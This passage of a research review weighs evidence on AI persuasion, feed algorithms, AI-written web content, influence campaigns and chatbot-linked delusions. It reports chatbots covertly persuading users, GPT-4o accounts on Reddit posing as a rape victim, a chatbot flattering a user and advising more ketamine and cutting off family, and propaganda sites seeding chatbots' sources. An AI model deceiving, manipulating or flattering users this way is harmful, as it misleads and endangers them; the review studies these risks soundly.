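A new group of people then made the same judgements, saw the network's answer each time and could change their own. They answered "sad" about half the time before working with the network and about 56% of the time while working with it. Their bias grew significantly more than when people learned from other people, partly because the network was more biased than a person and partly because people treated an AI's answers differently from a person's. People often underestimated how much the network had influenced them. In another experiment, Glickman and Sharot showed people pictures of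 financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, which depicted them mostly as white men. Afterwards, people were more likely to pick a white man as the probable financial manager.

This is the clearest experimental evidence for homogenisation, because everyone who learns from the same network shifts in the same direction. The loop can also spread good judgement, because people who worked with an accurate AI became more accurate. Judging faces at a glance is very different from holding a political belief, which people can discuss and check. The experiment also covers only one turn of the loop, from people to a network to other people. A second network trained on the new answers would start with a bias of 56% instead of 53%, but whether the bias would keep growing depends on how often people also judge faces without the AI's help.

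## Field experiments in everyday chatbot and social media use

In nearly all the experiments described so far, people discussed a topic because a researcher had asked them to. In everyday use, people choose what to ask a chatbot and may not mention politics for weeks. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could change people's opinions under those conditions.

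Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that secretly argued against the user's existing view of an economic policy whenever the policy came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers spread, and as the equivalent change on a question with two possible answers.

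| Kind of persuasion | Shift in attitudes | Equivalent on a two-answer question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert arguments | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

One open conversation therefore had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into the kind of conversation that persuades them.

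The large effect of the open conversation shows that these people could change their minds about this policy and that the survey could detect it, which makes the small covert effect more informative. The estimate of the covert effect is also fairly precise. If the groups were about equal in size and few people dropped out, chance could shift a simple comparison between two groups by up to about 0.085 standard deviations either way. The true covert effect could then be zero, but it is unlikely to be much above 0.12, a third of the effect of the open conversation.

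### Why the covert chatbot did so little

The average effect may have been only 0.034 because the policy seldom came up. If a covert argument worked as well as an open conversation, that average would mean that only about 9% of the group ever received one. Covert arguments may also be weaker than open conversations. A brief remark in an answer about mortgages can make only one or two claims, and in the laboratory the persuaders who made the most claims changed the most minds. The effect of early remarks may also have worn off, since the remarks were spread over eight weeks while the open conversation came at the end.

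If the policy seldom came up, a chatbot that raised politics itself, or slanted its answers on a hundred topics instead of one, could have a much larger total effect. Adding topics would achieve less if covert arguments are weak even when people hear them.

Mainstream chatbots don't seem to do much open political persuasion at present. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, CITP Blog, 2026) describes an audit in which 160 people in five US states asked ChatGPT election questions from their own accounts in the last days before the midterms. They asked each question four times, twice with the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. ChatGPT endorsed a candidate in only 2 of its 576 answers to requests for voting advice. This count doesn't measure slant, because an answer can favour one side without endorsing anyone.

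Kalla's experiment also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it measures what covert persuasion adds to ordinary chatbot use and can't detect effects that ordinary use has on everyone. If all chatbots nudged their users towards the same mainstream opinion, opinions in all three groups would have shifted together.

### Changing the feed on Facebook and Instagram

Social media feeds show people political content they didn't ask for, so they are a useful place to test its influence. Around the 2020 US presidential election, academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to change what tens of thousands of consenting users saw.

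*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested replacing the usual ranking on Facebook and Instagram with a feed that showed the newest posts first. Over three months, users given this feed spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political knowledge and polarisation didn't measurably change.

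Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing the filter bubble directly in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. For three months, they showed about 23,000 Facebook users roughly a third less content from like-minded sources. None of their eight main measures of attitudes changed detectably, including how extreme people's views were and whether they believed false claims.

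In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) paid people to leave the platforms altogether by deactivating their accounts for the six weeks before the vote. This also had close to zero effect on polarisation. Leaving Facebook may have slightly reduced support for Donald Trump, but that result fell short of the standard of evidence the researchers had set in advance.

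Meta was changing its ordinary feed during the experiment with the newest-first feed. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) showed in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that emergency measures around the election had reduced the amount of unreliable news in the ordinary feed. The experiment therefore compared the newest-first feed with an algorithm that showed less unreliable news than usual.

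### Changing the feed on X

Later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes one run without the company's help. About 1,250 people installed a browser extension that used an LLM to identify posts expressing hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. For ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, the extension moved these posts down the feed for some people and up for others. People who saw fewer of them felt about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder.

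In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American X users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Some users had started on each feed, so the researchers could study switches in both directions. Switching to the algorithmic feed made users' views more conservative on several questions, including policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Trump and the war in Ukraine. Switching to the chronological feed had no comparable effect in the opposite direction.

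The researchers traced this asymmetry to the accounts people followed. X's algorithm promoted conservative activists, and some users who saw their posts started to follow them. When these users went back to a chronological feed, they still saw the activists' posts. This lasting effect of a temporary change in the software is the closest thing to lock-in in any of these experiments, though it was mild because users could unfollow the accounts. Neither switch significantly changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the other party.

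This may also explain some of the null results from 2020. Those experiments removed or weakened parts of a feed that most participants had used for years. If the feed had already shaped whom they followed and what they believed, changing it for three months might have no effect, even if its earlier influence was large. The null results are good evidence that changing the feed won't quickly reverse polarisation, but much weaker evidence that the feed played no part in causing it.

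The experiments also changed different things. Nyhan and colleagues changed whose posts people saw, whereas Piccardi and colleagues selected posts for their hostility and then measured hostility. Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some may cancel out. On Facebook, for example, people saw more untrustworthy content but fewer insults. The choice of questions probably mattered too, because most Americans in 2020 had known for years which party they disliked, while in 2023 many were still deciding what to think about the investigations and the war. The direction of the effect on X reflects what its algorithm promoted in 2023 and may be different on other feeds.

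### The sceptics' case

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepts the laboratory results but argues that getting people's attention is harder than being persuasive, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most research on AI persuasion studies people who have no choice about being exposed to it.

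The costs support Simon's point about attention. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen and colleagues, 2025), which he cites, estimates that persuading one voter with an LLM costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The conversation costs very little, so most of the remaining expense presumably goes on finding people who will have one, which a better or cheaper model would hardly change.

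*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) looks for effects in the 2026 midterms. In one campaign that sent voters text messages from a chatbot, 1.7% replied, and 10–20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. Even if every reply led to a conversation as effective as the open one in Kalla's experiment, only about 0.36% of the voters contacted would change sides. The Yale researchers who advertised political chats on Facebook had also had a low response.

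Tadepalli also argues from the election results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans. If the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. This is decent evidence against a huge effect, but it can't rule out a small one, because a four-point polling error would hide a one-point advantage. Advertisements also can't answer objections, which is much of what chatbots do in laboratory studies.

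Tadepalli calls the laboratory studies "easy-mode persuasion" because participants have volunteered their attention, treat the AI as a trustworthy source and let it write long, coherent paragraphs. Tadepalli adds that people willing to take part probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly, which is plausible but hard to check. Tadepalli deliberately leaves out AI that controls a platform's recommendations, so the experiments on X don't contradict the argument.

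One covert trial suggests that AI can persuade people outside the laboratory if they want to hear arguments. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), a Forethought article, describes how researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. The accounts changed minds more successfully than about 98% of the forum's human users. In OpenAI's test, in which contractors rated the model's written arguments, GPT-4o had reached only about the 78th percentile.

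The trial was unethical, and the accounts posted lies that no ethics board would allow in a laboratory, such as claiming to be a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. Linch thinks the lies make the trial more realistic, since people who want to manipulate others will lie too. But everyone who posts on r/ChangeMyView has asked for counterarguments, so the accounts already had the attention that Simon says is difficult to get. Linch still gives more weight to how few effects are visible in the world than to the experiments, and guesses that AI is currently between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in general.

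The field results are therefore compatible with the laboratory ones. They suggest that few people have long conversations with a persuasive chatbot unless somebody arranges it, and the danger would increase if people started having them by choice.

### Small effects on many people

One reply to the sceptics is that even a tiny effect matters if enough people experience it. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and one percentage point of 100 million voters is a million people. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* notes that political advertising probably shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, and that shifts of this size can still matter a great deal in a close race.

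Kalla's figure doesn't support that calculation very well. The true effect may be zero, and multiplying the estimate by 100 million doesn't make it more certain. The chatbot also argued against whatever each person believed, so it pushed supporters of the policy one way and opponents the other. If both sides were the same size and equally easy to move, total support wouldn't change. A company that wanted to swing an election would have to push everyone toward the same side. Many of its users would already be on that side, so the arguments couldn't switch them to it.

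### Trust that builds over years

Eight weeks is also short compared with a friendship. *Risks from AI persuasion* sees the danger as arising when people spend much of their time with an AI system, and an assistant that has been right about someone's taxes and health for five years may influence them more than one they recently started using. No field experiment has lasted long enough to test this.

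Whether small effects build up depends on how fast they fade. If covert persuasion moved people by 0.034 standard deviations every eight weeks and nothing faded, the total after five years would be about 1.1 standard deviations, three times the effect of Kalla's open conversation. But persuasion usually fades. Chen and colleagues had people talk with a chatbot about immigration and found that 57% of the effect remained after five weeks. If the covert effect faded at that rate, about 40% of it would survive each eight-week period, and the total would level off at around 0.06 standard deviations.

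Neither assumption is quite right. Effects often fade quickly at first and then more slowly, which would leave a larger total than 0.06. The calculation also ignores growing trust, which would make later arguments more effective than earlier ones. A useful experiment would randomly assign people to receive the same assistant either several years before the test or just before it, then check whether the same covert arguments moved the long-term users further. Random assignment is needed because people who choose to keep an assistant for years probably trusted it to begin with.

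### Topics on which people have no opinion yet

The reply about new topics has better support. Kalla's chatbot argued against an opinion people already held. On a new bill or a distant war, a chatbot may give someone the first account they hear, before they have formed an opinion that would lead them to resist it. The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues fits this, since the feed changed people's views on current events but not their party. The laboratory results also fit, since chatbots moved people much less on presidential candidates than on obscure policies. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue, at 7.0 points compared with 5.4.

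First impressions could help lock in beliefs if people use them to judge what they hear later. Somebody who first learned about a war from a slanted summary might find an accurate report biased. But people's opinions on unfamiliar topics are usually weak, so a second source could also change them easily. Researchers could test this by giving people a slanted account of an unfamiliar topic through their usual chatbot, then seeing how they respond to accurate reporting a few months later.

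### Testing for beliefs that don't move

All of these experiments measure changes in opinion, so they can miss lock-in, where opinions fail to change when they should. If an assistant filtered out every good reason to reconsider a false belief, its user would give the same answer in week eight as in week one. An experiment that measured only the change in her opinion would record an effect of zero, the same as for an assistant with no influence.

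An experiment can show that an assistant keeps people in a false belief only if some people in the comparison group abandon it. If 2% of people would normally do so within two months and the assistant cut this to 1%, researchers would need around 2,300 believers in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. That is about twice as many people as Kalla had in each of three groups, assuming the groups were equal in size. The gap might be easy to see over ten years, but nobody has run an experiment that long.

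The null result in the Facebook experiment by Nyhan and colleagues can fit opposite explanations. People saw less from like-minded sources for three months, but their beliefs stayed the same. This counts against a fragile epistemic bubble that a different mix of sources would burst in that time. It is not evidence for or against echo chambers, as Nguyen argued about similar findings. People's beliefs would also have stayed the same if Facebook had little influence on them in the first place.

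Researchers could test for entrenchment more directly by giving everyone the same strong evidence against their view at the end of the experiment. Members of an entrenched group would change their views less than the others. Kalla's third group comes close to this test. After eight weeks with an unmodified chatbot, people's opinions still shifted by 0.36 standard deviations in a single conversation, so ordinary use had clearly not stopped them from changing their minds about that policy.

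The experiment would also need a group that had the open conversation without using a chatbot first, to show whether chatbot use had made people harder to persuade. A group that spent the eight weeks with a highly sycophantic chatbot would be useful too, because agreement seems more likely than argument to preserve a belief. A test for lock-in would have to include arguments from sources other than AI. The persuader in Kalla's open conversation was a chatbot, so people who had come to trust AI over everyone else would still have listened to it, but they might have ignored the same arguments from a newspaper or a neighbour.

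## Observed AI content, influence campaigns and individual cases

Evidence about the web, propaganda or rare mental crises has to come from observation. Researchers usually have nothing to compare their observations with, because they can't see how the internet would have developed without ChatGPT.

### How much of the web AI writes

Several teams have run detectors, programs that look for patterns typical of LLM writing, on samples from large web archives. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) and the Pew Research Center essay *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) cover pages of all ages. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) covers newly published websites. The marketing agency Graphite sampled articles, and its results appear in Axios' *AI hasn't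 overtaken human writers online* (2026). In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) looked for websites that consist mostly of AI text.

| Source | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in any language, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | Over a third |
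| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, mid-2025 | About 35% |
| Axios, reporting Graphite | New English articles and lists, early 2025 to March 2026 | About 50% |
| He and Govindan | English websites made up mostly of AI text, January to July 2026 | At least 21% |

Graphite found that AI's share of new articles stopped growing in early 2025. Visokay and colleagues found that its share of all pages has grown faster since then, by 8.1 percentage points a year compared with 4.6 in the two years before. Both findings could be right, because if half of new pages contain AI text, the share of the whole web will keep rising towards half as new pages accumulate.

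Visokay and colleagues measured how often their main detector made mistakes. They ran it on pages archived before 2022, when people wrote nearly everything online, so almost every page it flagged was an error. It wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. They then used texts known to come from AI to estimate how often the detector missed AI writing. These two error rates make it possible to calculate the true share of AI pages. For example, if a detector flags 25% of all pages, wrongly flags 5% of human pages and catches 70% of AI pages, the true share is (25 − 5) / (70 − 5), or about 31%.

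Two teams using the same detector got different estimates of the share of English pages that are AI content, 10% and 33%. Part of the gap arises because Bestvater and colleagues, who got 10%, reported the detector's raw results without correcting for AI pages it missed. If the detector caught 72% of AI pages, as it did in one of the tests by Visokay and colleagues, the corrected figure would be about 13%. The rest of the gap probably comes from the teams' different thresholds for flagging a page. Bestvater and colleagues' version flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, so it was stricter and would have missed more of the text that AI had only lightly edited. Estimates of how much of the web is AI content therefore depend a lot on whether they count people's own writing after a chatbot has polished it. Bestvater and colleagues' figure for newer pages is also less reliable because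 only 10–15% of pages carry a publication date, and Pew Research Center notes that these are not a random subset.

Detectors also fall behind the models. In September 2026 He and Govindan made 67 websites with the latest version of a commercial AI site builder, and their method recognised none of them as AI-written. A paid detector identified every post they sampled from these sites, but running it on 100,000 sites would have cost over $100,000.

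### How much of it people see

Much of this text is on pages that few people visit. Visokay and colleagues ranked websites by how many other well-connected sites link to them. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages on the roughly 900 most central sites, which include the Internet Archive and Harvard, and on 27.5% of pages on the least central sites. The latter include the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a German hair salon, where AI text is unlikely to lock anyone into a false belief.

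Search engines bring some AI-written content to readers. He and Govindan put 10,000 how-to questions to Bing in 2025, and for 44% of them at least one of the top ten results came from a mostly AI-written site. That would happen if about 6% of individual results came from such sites. Bing ranked the mostly AI-written sites almost as high as other sites. Graphite found that people had written 86% of the articles ranking in Google Search, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

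Some of these sites only appear to be independent of each other. He and Govindan found 18 that paid their advertising income into one account and together held more than 290,000 posts. Each site credited all its articles to a single invented author with an AI-generated portrait. A reader who checked a recipe on three of them would get no independent confirmation, like the man in Wittgenstein's example who buys several copies of the same newspaper to check that a story is true.

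*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) examined 186,000 articles from the summer of 2025 and found that AI had written all or part of about 9%, more often in small local papers. In 200 flagged articles that the researchers checked by hand, 96.5% of the authors had not disclosed using AI. Opinion pieces in three national papers were 6.4 times as likely to contain AI text as news articles in the same papers.

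Chatbots then use this material in their answers. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. A detector flagged about 16% of the sources they cited as AI-generated. In this part of the feedback loop, one AI system's output becomes another's evidence, though a flagged source may still be accurate.

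These counts all exclude the answers that chatbots and search engines write on the spot, which may be the AI text people read most. The analytics firm Similarweb estimates that Google's AI summaries appear on nearly four in ten US searches, as reported in The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*. About half of US adults use chatbots and 24% use them daily, according to Bestvater and colleagues. Far fewer people seem to use them for news. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* (2025), which surveyed people in 48 countries and territories, 7% of respondents said they used chatbots for news each week, as did 15% of those under 25. These figures have probably risen since, and they may leave out people who read AI summaries above their search results but don't think of them as chatbots.

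### Fewer public questions and fewer visits

In the knowledge-collapse model, people who get their answers from AI stop adding to what others can learn. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions in public, seems to fit this pattern. According to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July*, the site received 17,938 questions in December 2024, 3,314 a year later and 1,442 in July 2026, 99.3% below its March 2014 peak.

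But the peak came more than eight years before ChatGPT, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* also dates the start of the decline to around 2014, so chatbots can't be the whole explanation. The best evidence that they are part of it comes from a study that Kallel and El Louadi cite. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, questions fell by about a quarter relative to similar platforms and to places with restricted access to ChatGPT. This supports a real effect in that period, but is weaker evidence of how much of the later collapse is due to AI.

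Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes research in which questions on existing topics fell by 13.4% after ChatGPT's release, while questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9%. If people only stop asking what others have already answered, shared knowledge loses little. But this pattern can't have lasted on Stack Overflow, because the rise amounted to about 1,672 extra questions a month, more than the site received in total in July 2026. Counting questions on one site can't show whether programmers have taken their new problems to other public places or to private chats.

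The evidence from Wikipedia is weaker. Pew Research Center reports that human page views were about 8% lower in 2025 than in the same months of 2024. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, attributes the fall to generative AI and AI search summaries. Digital Watch's *Wikipedia faces traffic decline as AI and social video reshape online search* adds that the foundation also blames short videos, and that the fall became visible after the foundation improved its bot detection. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* quotes the foundation's concern that fewer visits may eventually mean fewer volunteers and donors. Because the theory is about contributors rather than readers, the number of active editors would be a better test of it than page views.

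### The variety of what people ask

If people and AI systems are learning from each other in a loop, people's ideas should become less varied over time. Qiu and colleagues, whose theorem describes how such a loop could lock in a false belief, looked for this decline in variety in WildChat. This dataset contains 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through another website over about a year. The researchers set aside 97,809 conversations that looked mostly like automated use. They used a language model to extract about 5.4 million concepts from the collection and arranged them in a tree, from broad groups to specific concepts. The main analysis covers the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

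To measure diversity, they pick two concepts at random from users' messages and find the smallest branch of the tree that contains both. If the whole tree has $T$ concepts and that branch has $B$, the diversity score is

$$D = 1 - \frac{\log \mathbb{E}[T/B]}{\log T}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over pairs. In a tree of a million concepts, the score is 1 if every pair has only the root in common, 0.5 if every pair belongs to a branch of 1,000 concepts, and 0 if all the concepts are identical. Repetition counts very heavily. If a single concept made up just 3% of all mentions and everything else were unrelated, the score would already be down to about 0.5. A modest number of people returning to one subject could therefore move it a long way.

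Qiu and colleagues tested for the loop around the dates when the site switched to a new version of a model. Developers train new versions on more recent human data, so if the loop is real, diversity should start falling faster after a switch. They compared the slope of the diversity trend just before and after each date, using a regression kink design. Most other influences, such as a shift in who uses the site, should change the slope gradually, so an abrupt change on the day of a switch suggests that the switch caused it.

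On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three switches for which they had data, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5. The rest of the results are mixed:

- For the later GPT-3.5 switch, most of the other diversity measures showed no significant change, and one pointed towards more diversity.
- Over the whole period, the diversity of moral, political and religious concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5.
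- Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures fell after switches once the researchers had allowed for who the users were and how they used the site. Only two of the six falls were statistically significant, and the main measure was not one of them.

Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence because something else may have changed at the same times, and they aren't certain why the drops happen. A fairly obvious candidate is that a new version differs from the old one in many ways besides the human data it learned from. If it writes better code or refuses more political questions, people will ask it for different things, and the trend will change without any feedback loop. The messages also show what people asked a chatbot, which is a poor guide to what they believe. Qiu and colleagues suggest that researchers could get better evidence with a browser extension that alters chatbots'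 answers for randomly chosen users.

### Published writing that sounds the same

Dolezal and colleagues looked for a similar narrowing in what people publish. Websites with AI text were 33% more alike in meaning than websites without it, and similarity was higher in months when AI text was more common. Similarity was still low in absolute terms, averaging 0.070 between sites with AI text and 0.053 between sites without it, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning.

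Part of this difference may come from the kinds of people who use AI. He and Govindan found that 80% of mostly AI-written sites had a clear financial motive, compared with 60% of other sites. A fairer test would compare AI and human pages on the same subject, because two plumbers' sales pages will resemble each other whoever writes them. The difference in tone seems harder to explain this way, since AI sites scored about twice as high for positive sentiment. If AI text does leave out complaints and disagreement, it could put readers in an epistemic bubble without anybody intending it.

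Dolezal and colleagues found no significant loss of variety in writing style, but they had only 33 months of data. The correlation they found was 0.24, and with so few months it would have to be at least about 0.34 to count as significant. Bestvater and colleagues did find signs of a shared vocabulary, though people can use the same words and still disagree. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, em dashes became about twice as common between 2023 and 2026, and words that chatbots favour, such as "delve" and "testament", became more than twice as common.

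About 75% of the American adults whom Dolezal and colleagues surveyed believed that AI was making them run into more false information online, but false statements were no more common in months with more AI text. The newspaper study, however, compared individual articles and found that those flagged as AI-generated were 8.2 times as likely to contain made-up claims as those labelled human. Perhaps AI introduces more errors into news because a chatbot writing a news report has to supply names and events that it may lack information about, while one writing for a hair salon does not. Or the monthly comparison may be too crude. If the public has overestimated the damage, people may also be distrusting accurate pages.

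### Russian and Iranian campaigns

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI said that it had banned accounts belonging to Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. According to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), both campaigns combined ChatGPT with much older methods. The Russian operators set up a fake research centre in Latin America and staffed it with local people who apparently didn't know who they were working for. They used ChatGPT to forge documents that looked like leaks, and some of the claims in them spread widely enough that officials denied them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under their names. They also used ChatGPT to write social media comments, but hardly anyone seems to have noticed them.

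The pattern fits the sceptics' view that getting attention is harder than producing text. Comments are the easiest thing for a chatbot to mass-produce, and they did worst. The content that reached an audience had, or seemed to have, the backing of a research institute or an editor. People use such backing as an indirect sign of whom to trust, and the operators put most of their ingenuity into faking it. AI made the forgeries easier to produce, but spies forged documents long before AI existed, and there is no way to tell how far the same claims would have spread with a human forger.

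OpenAI can report only the campaigns that used its products and that it caught. Its reports would miss a group that ran an open model on its own computers, or one careful enough to avoid detection. The known campaigns are therefore probably clumsier than average. An official denial or a published article is evidence that a claim reached people, but not that anyone came to believe it.

### Text written for chatbots to read

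Propagandists who struggle to reach people directly might try to get their material into chatbots' answers. Allaham and Diakopoulos mention companies that publish AI-written lists of the "best" products with their own in first place, hoping that chatbots will repeat the ranking. They also found that chatbots cite a fairly small set of sites repeatedly and a very large number of others rarely, so an obscure new site has some chance of appearing in an answer. They cite research showing that reputable news sites are more likely than misinformation sites to block the programs that gather text for AI, which leaves misinformation sites with less competition.

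The best-known political example is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian propaganda and have few human readers. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. NewsGuard built its test around 15 claims that the network was known to have spread, and some of its prompts imitated a person who wanted help spreading them, so the result does not reflect ordinary use.

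Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, ran their own small test and found much lower rates. Chatbots repeated disinformation in 5% of answers and referred to the network's sites in 8%. These references tended to appear on subjects that reliable sources had covered little, which researchers call data voids. On that account, the network fills gaps left by better sources rather than overpowering them. This would make chatbots most vulnerable on obscure or very recent events, where people's own opinions are also weakest.

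Neither test can show what the chatbots would have said without the network, because the same claims also circulate on Russian state media and social networks. Researchers could find out by publishing a harmless invented fact on a few new websites, keeping a second one offline, and asking chatbots about both.

### People who lose touch with reality

The most dramatic evidence comes from individual cases. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he became convinced that the world was fake and that he had to detach his mind from it to escape. The chatbot advised him to take more ketamine and break off contact with his family, and he did both. Another man, Allan Brooks, became convinced that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. The transcripts show that both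 men eventually suspected the chatbot of flattering them but continued to believe it for a time, which suggests that warnings may not be enough.

Chandra and colleagues cite a news report that the Human Line Project, a group that collects such cases, had documented almost 300 by late 2025. The number is likely to be higher now. They also mention at least 14 deaths linked to serious cases, some of which have led to lawsuits. The count doesn't measure how common the problem is, because it includes only cases in which the person or a relative noticed the problem, blamed a chatbot and found the project. It also doesn't show how many others had similar conversations and came to no harm.

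OpenAI is much better placed to estimate how many people are affected. In October 2025 it estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week, or about 560,000 of roughly 800 million at the time, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their messages. But people with these illnesses also use chatbots. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly 1 person in 300, or 0.33%, so OpenAI's figure could consist entirely of people who would have been ill anyway, or it could include many who would not. The two rates can't be compared directly because one is based on a week of chat messages and the other on diagnosis.

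Roughly 25 in every 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder for the first time each year. At that rate, about 25,000 of 100 million chatbot users would do so each year even if chatbots had no effect, and many of them would talk to a chatbot about their new beliefs. Three hundred recorded cases could therefore be coincidental, so they aren't evidence that the overall rate has risen. They don't rule out a rise either, because most cases may never be recorded.

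The transcripts are more informative than the totals because they can show a chatbot endorsing a delusion and suggesting what to do about it. The advice Torres received seems likely to have made some difference, but its effect is hard to separate from other causes. He was already taking ketamine, which can itself distort a person's sense of reality, and a chatbot can make an episode longer or more dangerous without having started it.

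Companies could get closer to an answer with data they already have, because they sometimes make a model more or less agreeable on a known date. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when it released and then withdrew a flattering GPT-4o update. If signs of delusion among existing users rose after such a change and fell after its reversal, coincidence would be a much less convincing explanation. The comparison would also have to track people's behaviour outside the chat, because a more agreeable chatbot might only encourage people to talk about delusions they already had.

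## Tests of designs meant to protect shared reasoning

A correction helps only if people see it and believe it. Seeing it is enough for people in an epistemic bubble, but people in an echo chamber tend not to believe it even when they see it. Most of the field evidence on protective designs comes from Community Notes, which X (then Twitter) launched in January 2021. Volunteers write short notes with sources for posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced similar systems, and Meta has ended its professional fact-checking programme in the United States.

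### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Under a majority vote, the larger political camp would decide which notes appear. Community Notes uses a bridging rule instead, which displays a note only if raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. An algorithm estimates each rater's viewpoint from past ratings, and the viewpoints turn out to match left and right quite closely. It models the rating that user $u$ gives note $n$, from 0 for "not helpful" to 1 for "helpful", as

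$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, $i_u$ is how generous the rater is, $f_u$ is the rater's viewpoint and $f_n$ is the note's slant. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the support for the note that the other terms don't explain. A note appears if $i_n$ is above 0.4 and $f_n$ is between −0.5 and 0.5, according to the basic rule described in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

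Suppose left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1, right-leaning raters have +1, and μ and $i_u$ add up to 0.3 for everyone. All 90 left-leaning raters find note A helpful, and all 10 right-leaning raters don't. The formula then predicts that someone midway between the camps would rate it 0.5, so $i_n$ is 0.2 and the note stays hidden despite 90% support. Note B has the support of 80% of each camp. Someone in the middle would rate it 0.8, which makes $i_n$ 0.5, and the note appears. (The real algorithm also lowers the scores of notes with few ratings.)

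Because the rule measures agreement, a falsehood that both camps like could pass and a truth that one camp hates could fail. The notes that appear seem mostly accurate, at least on one contested topic. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the system at X, cite a study that found 97% of the COVID-19 and vaccine notes it examined were entirely accurate (*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, 2026).

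### Notes that arrive late

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts on X from spring 2023 for which somebody had proposed a note. They compared each post that received a note with a weighted average of similar posts that didn't. Once a note appeared, people reposted the post 46% less than they otherwise would have. Over the post's whole life the reduction was only 11.6%, which implies that about three-quarters of the reposts it would have had without a note came before the note appeared. X displayed notes on only 16.9% of the posts tracked. If those posts were as popular as the others, notes prevented about 2% of all reposts of posts with a proposed note.

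Other figures also show long delays. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of the system's first four years, cites a finding that only 13.5% of helpful notes are in place by the time a post has received about half the attention it will ever get. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that it typically took 10.4 hours for someone to write the first note and another 7.2 hours for raters to reach a verdict. Faster writing could therefore remove a bit more than half of the delay, but the rest comes from waiting for people with different viewpoints to agree.

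### Notes written by AI

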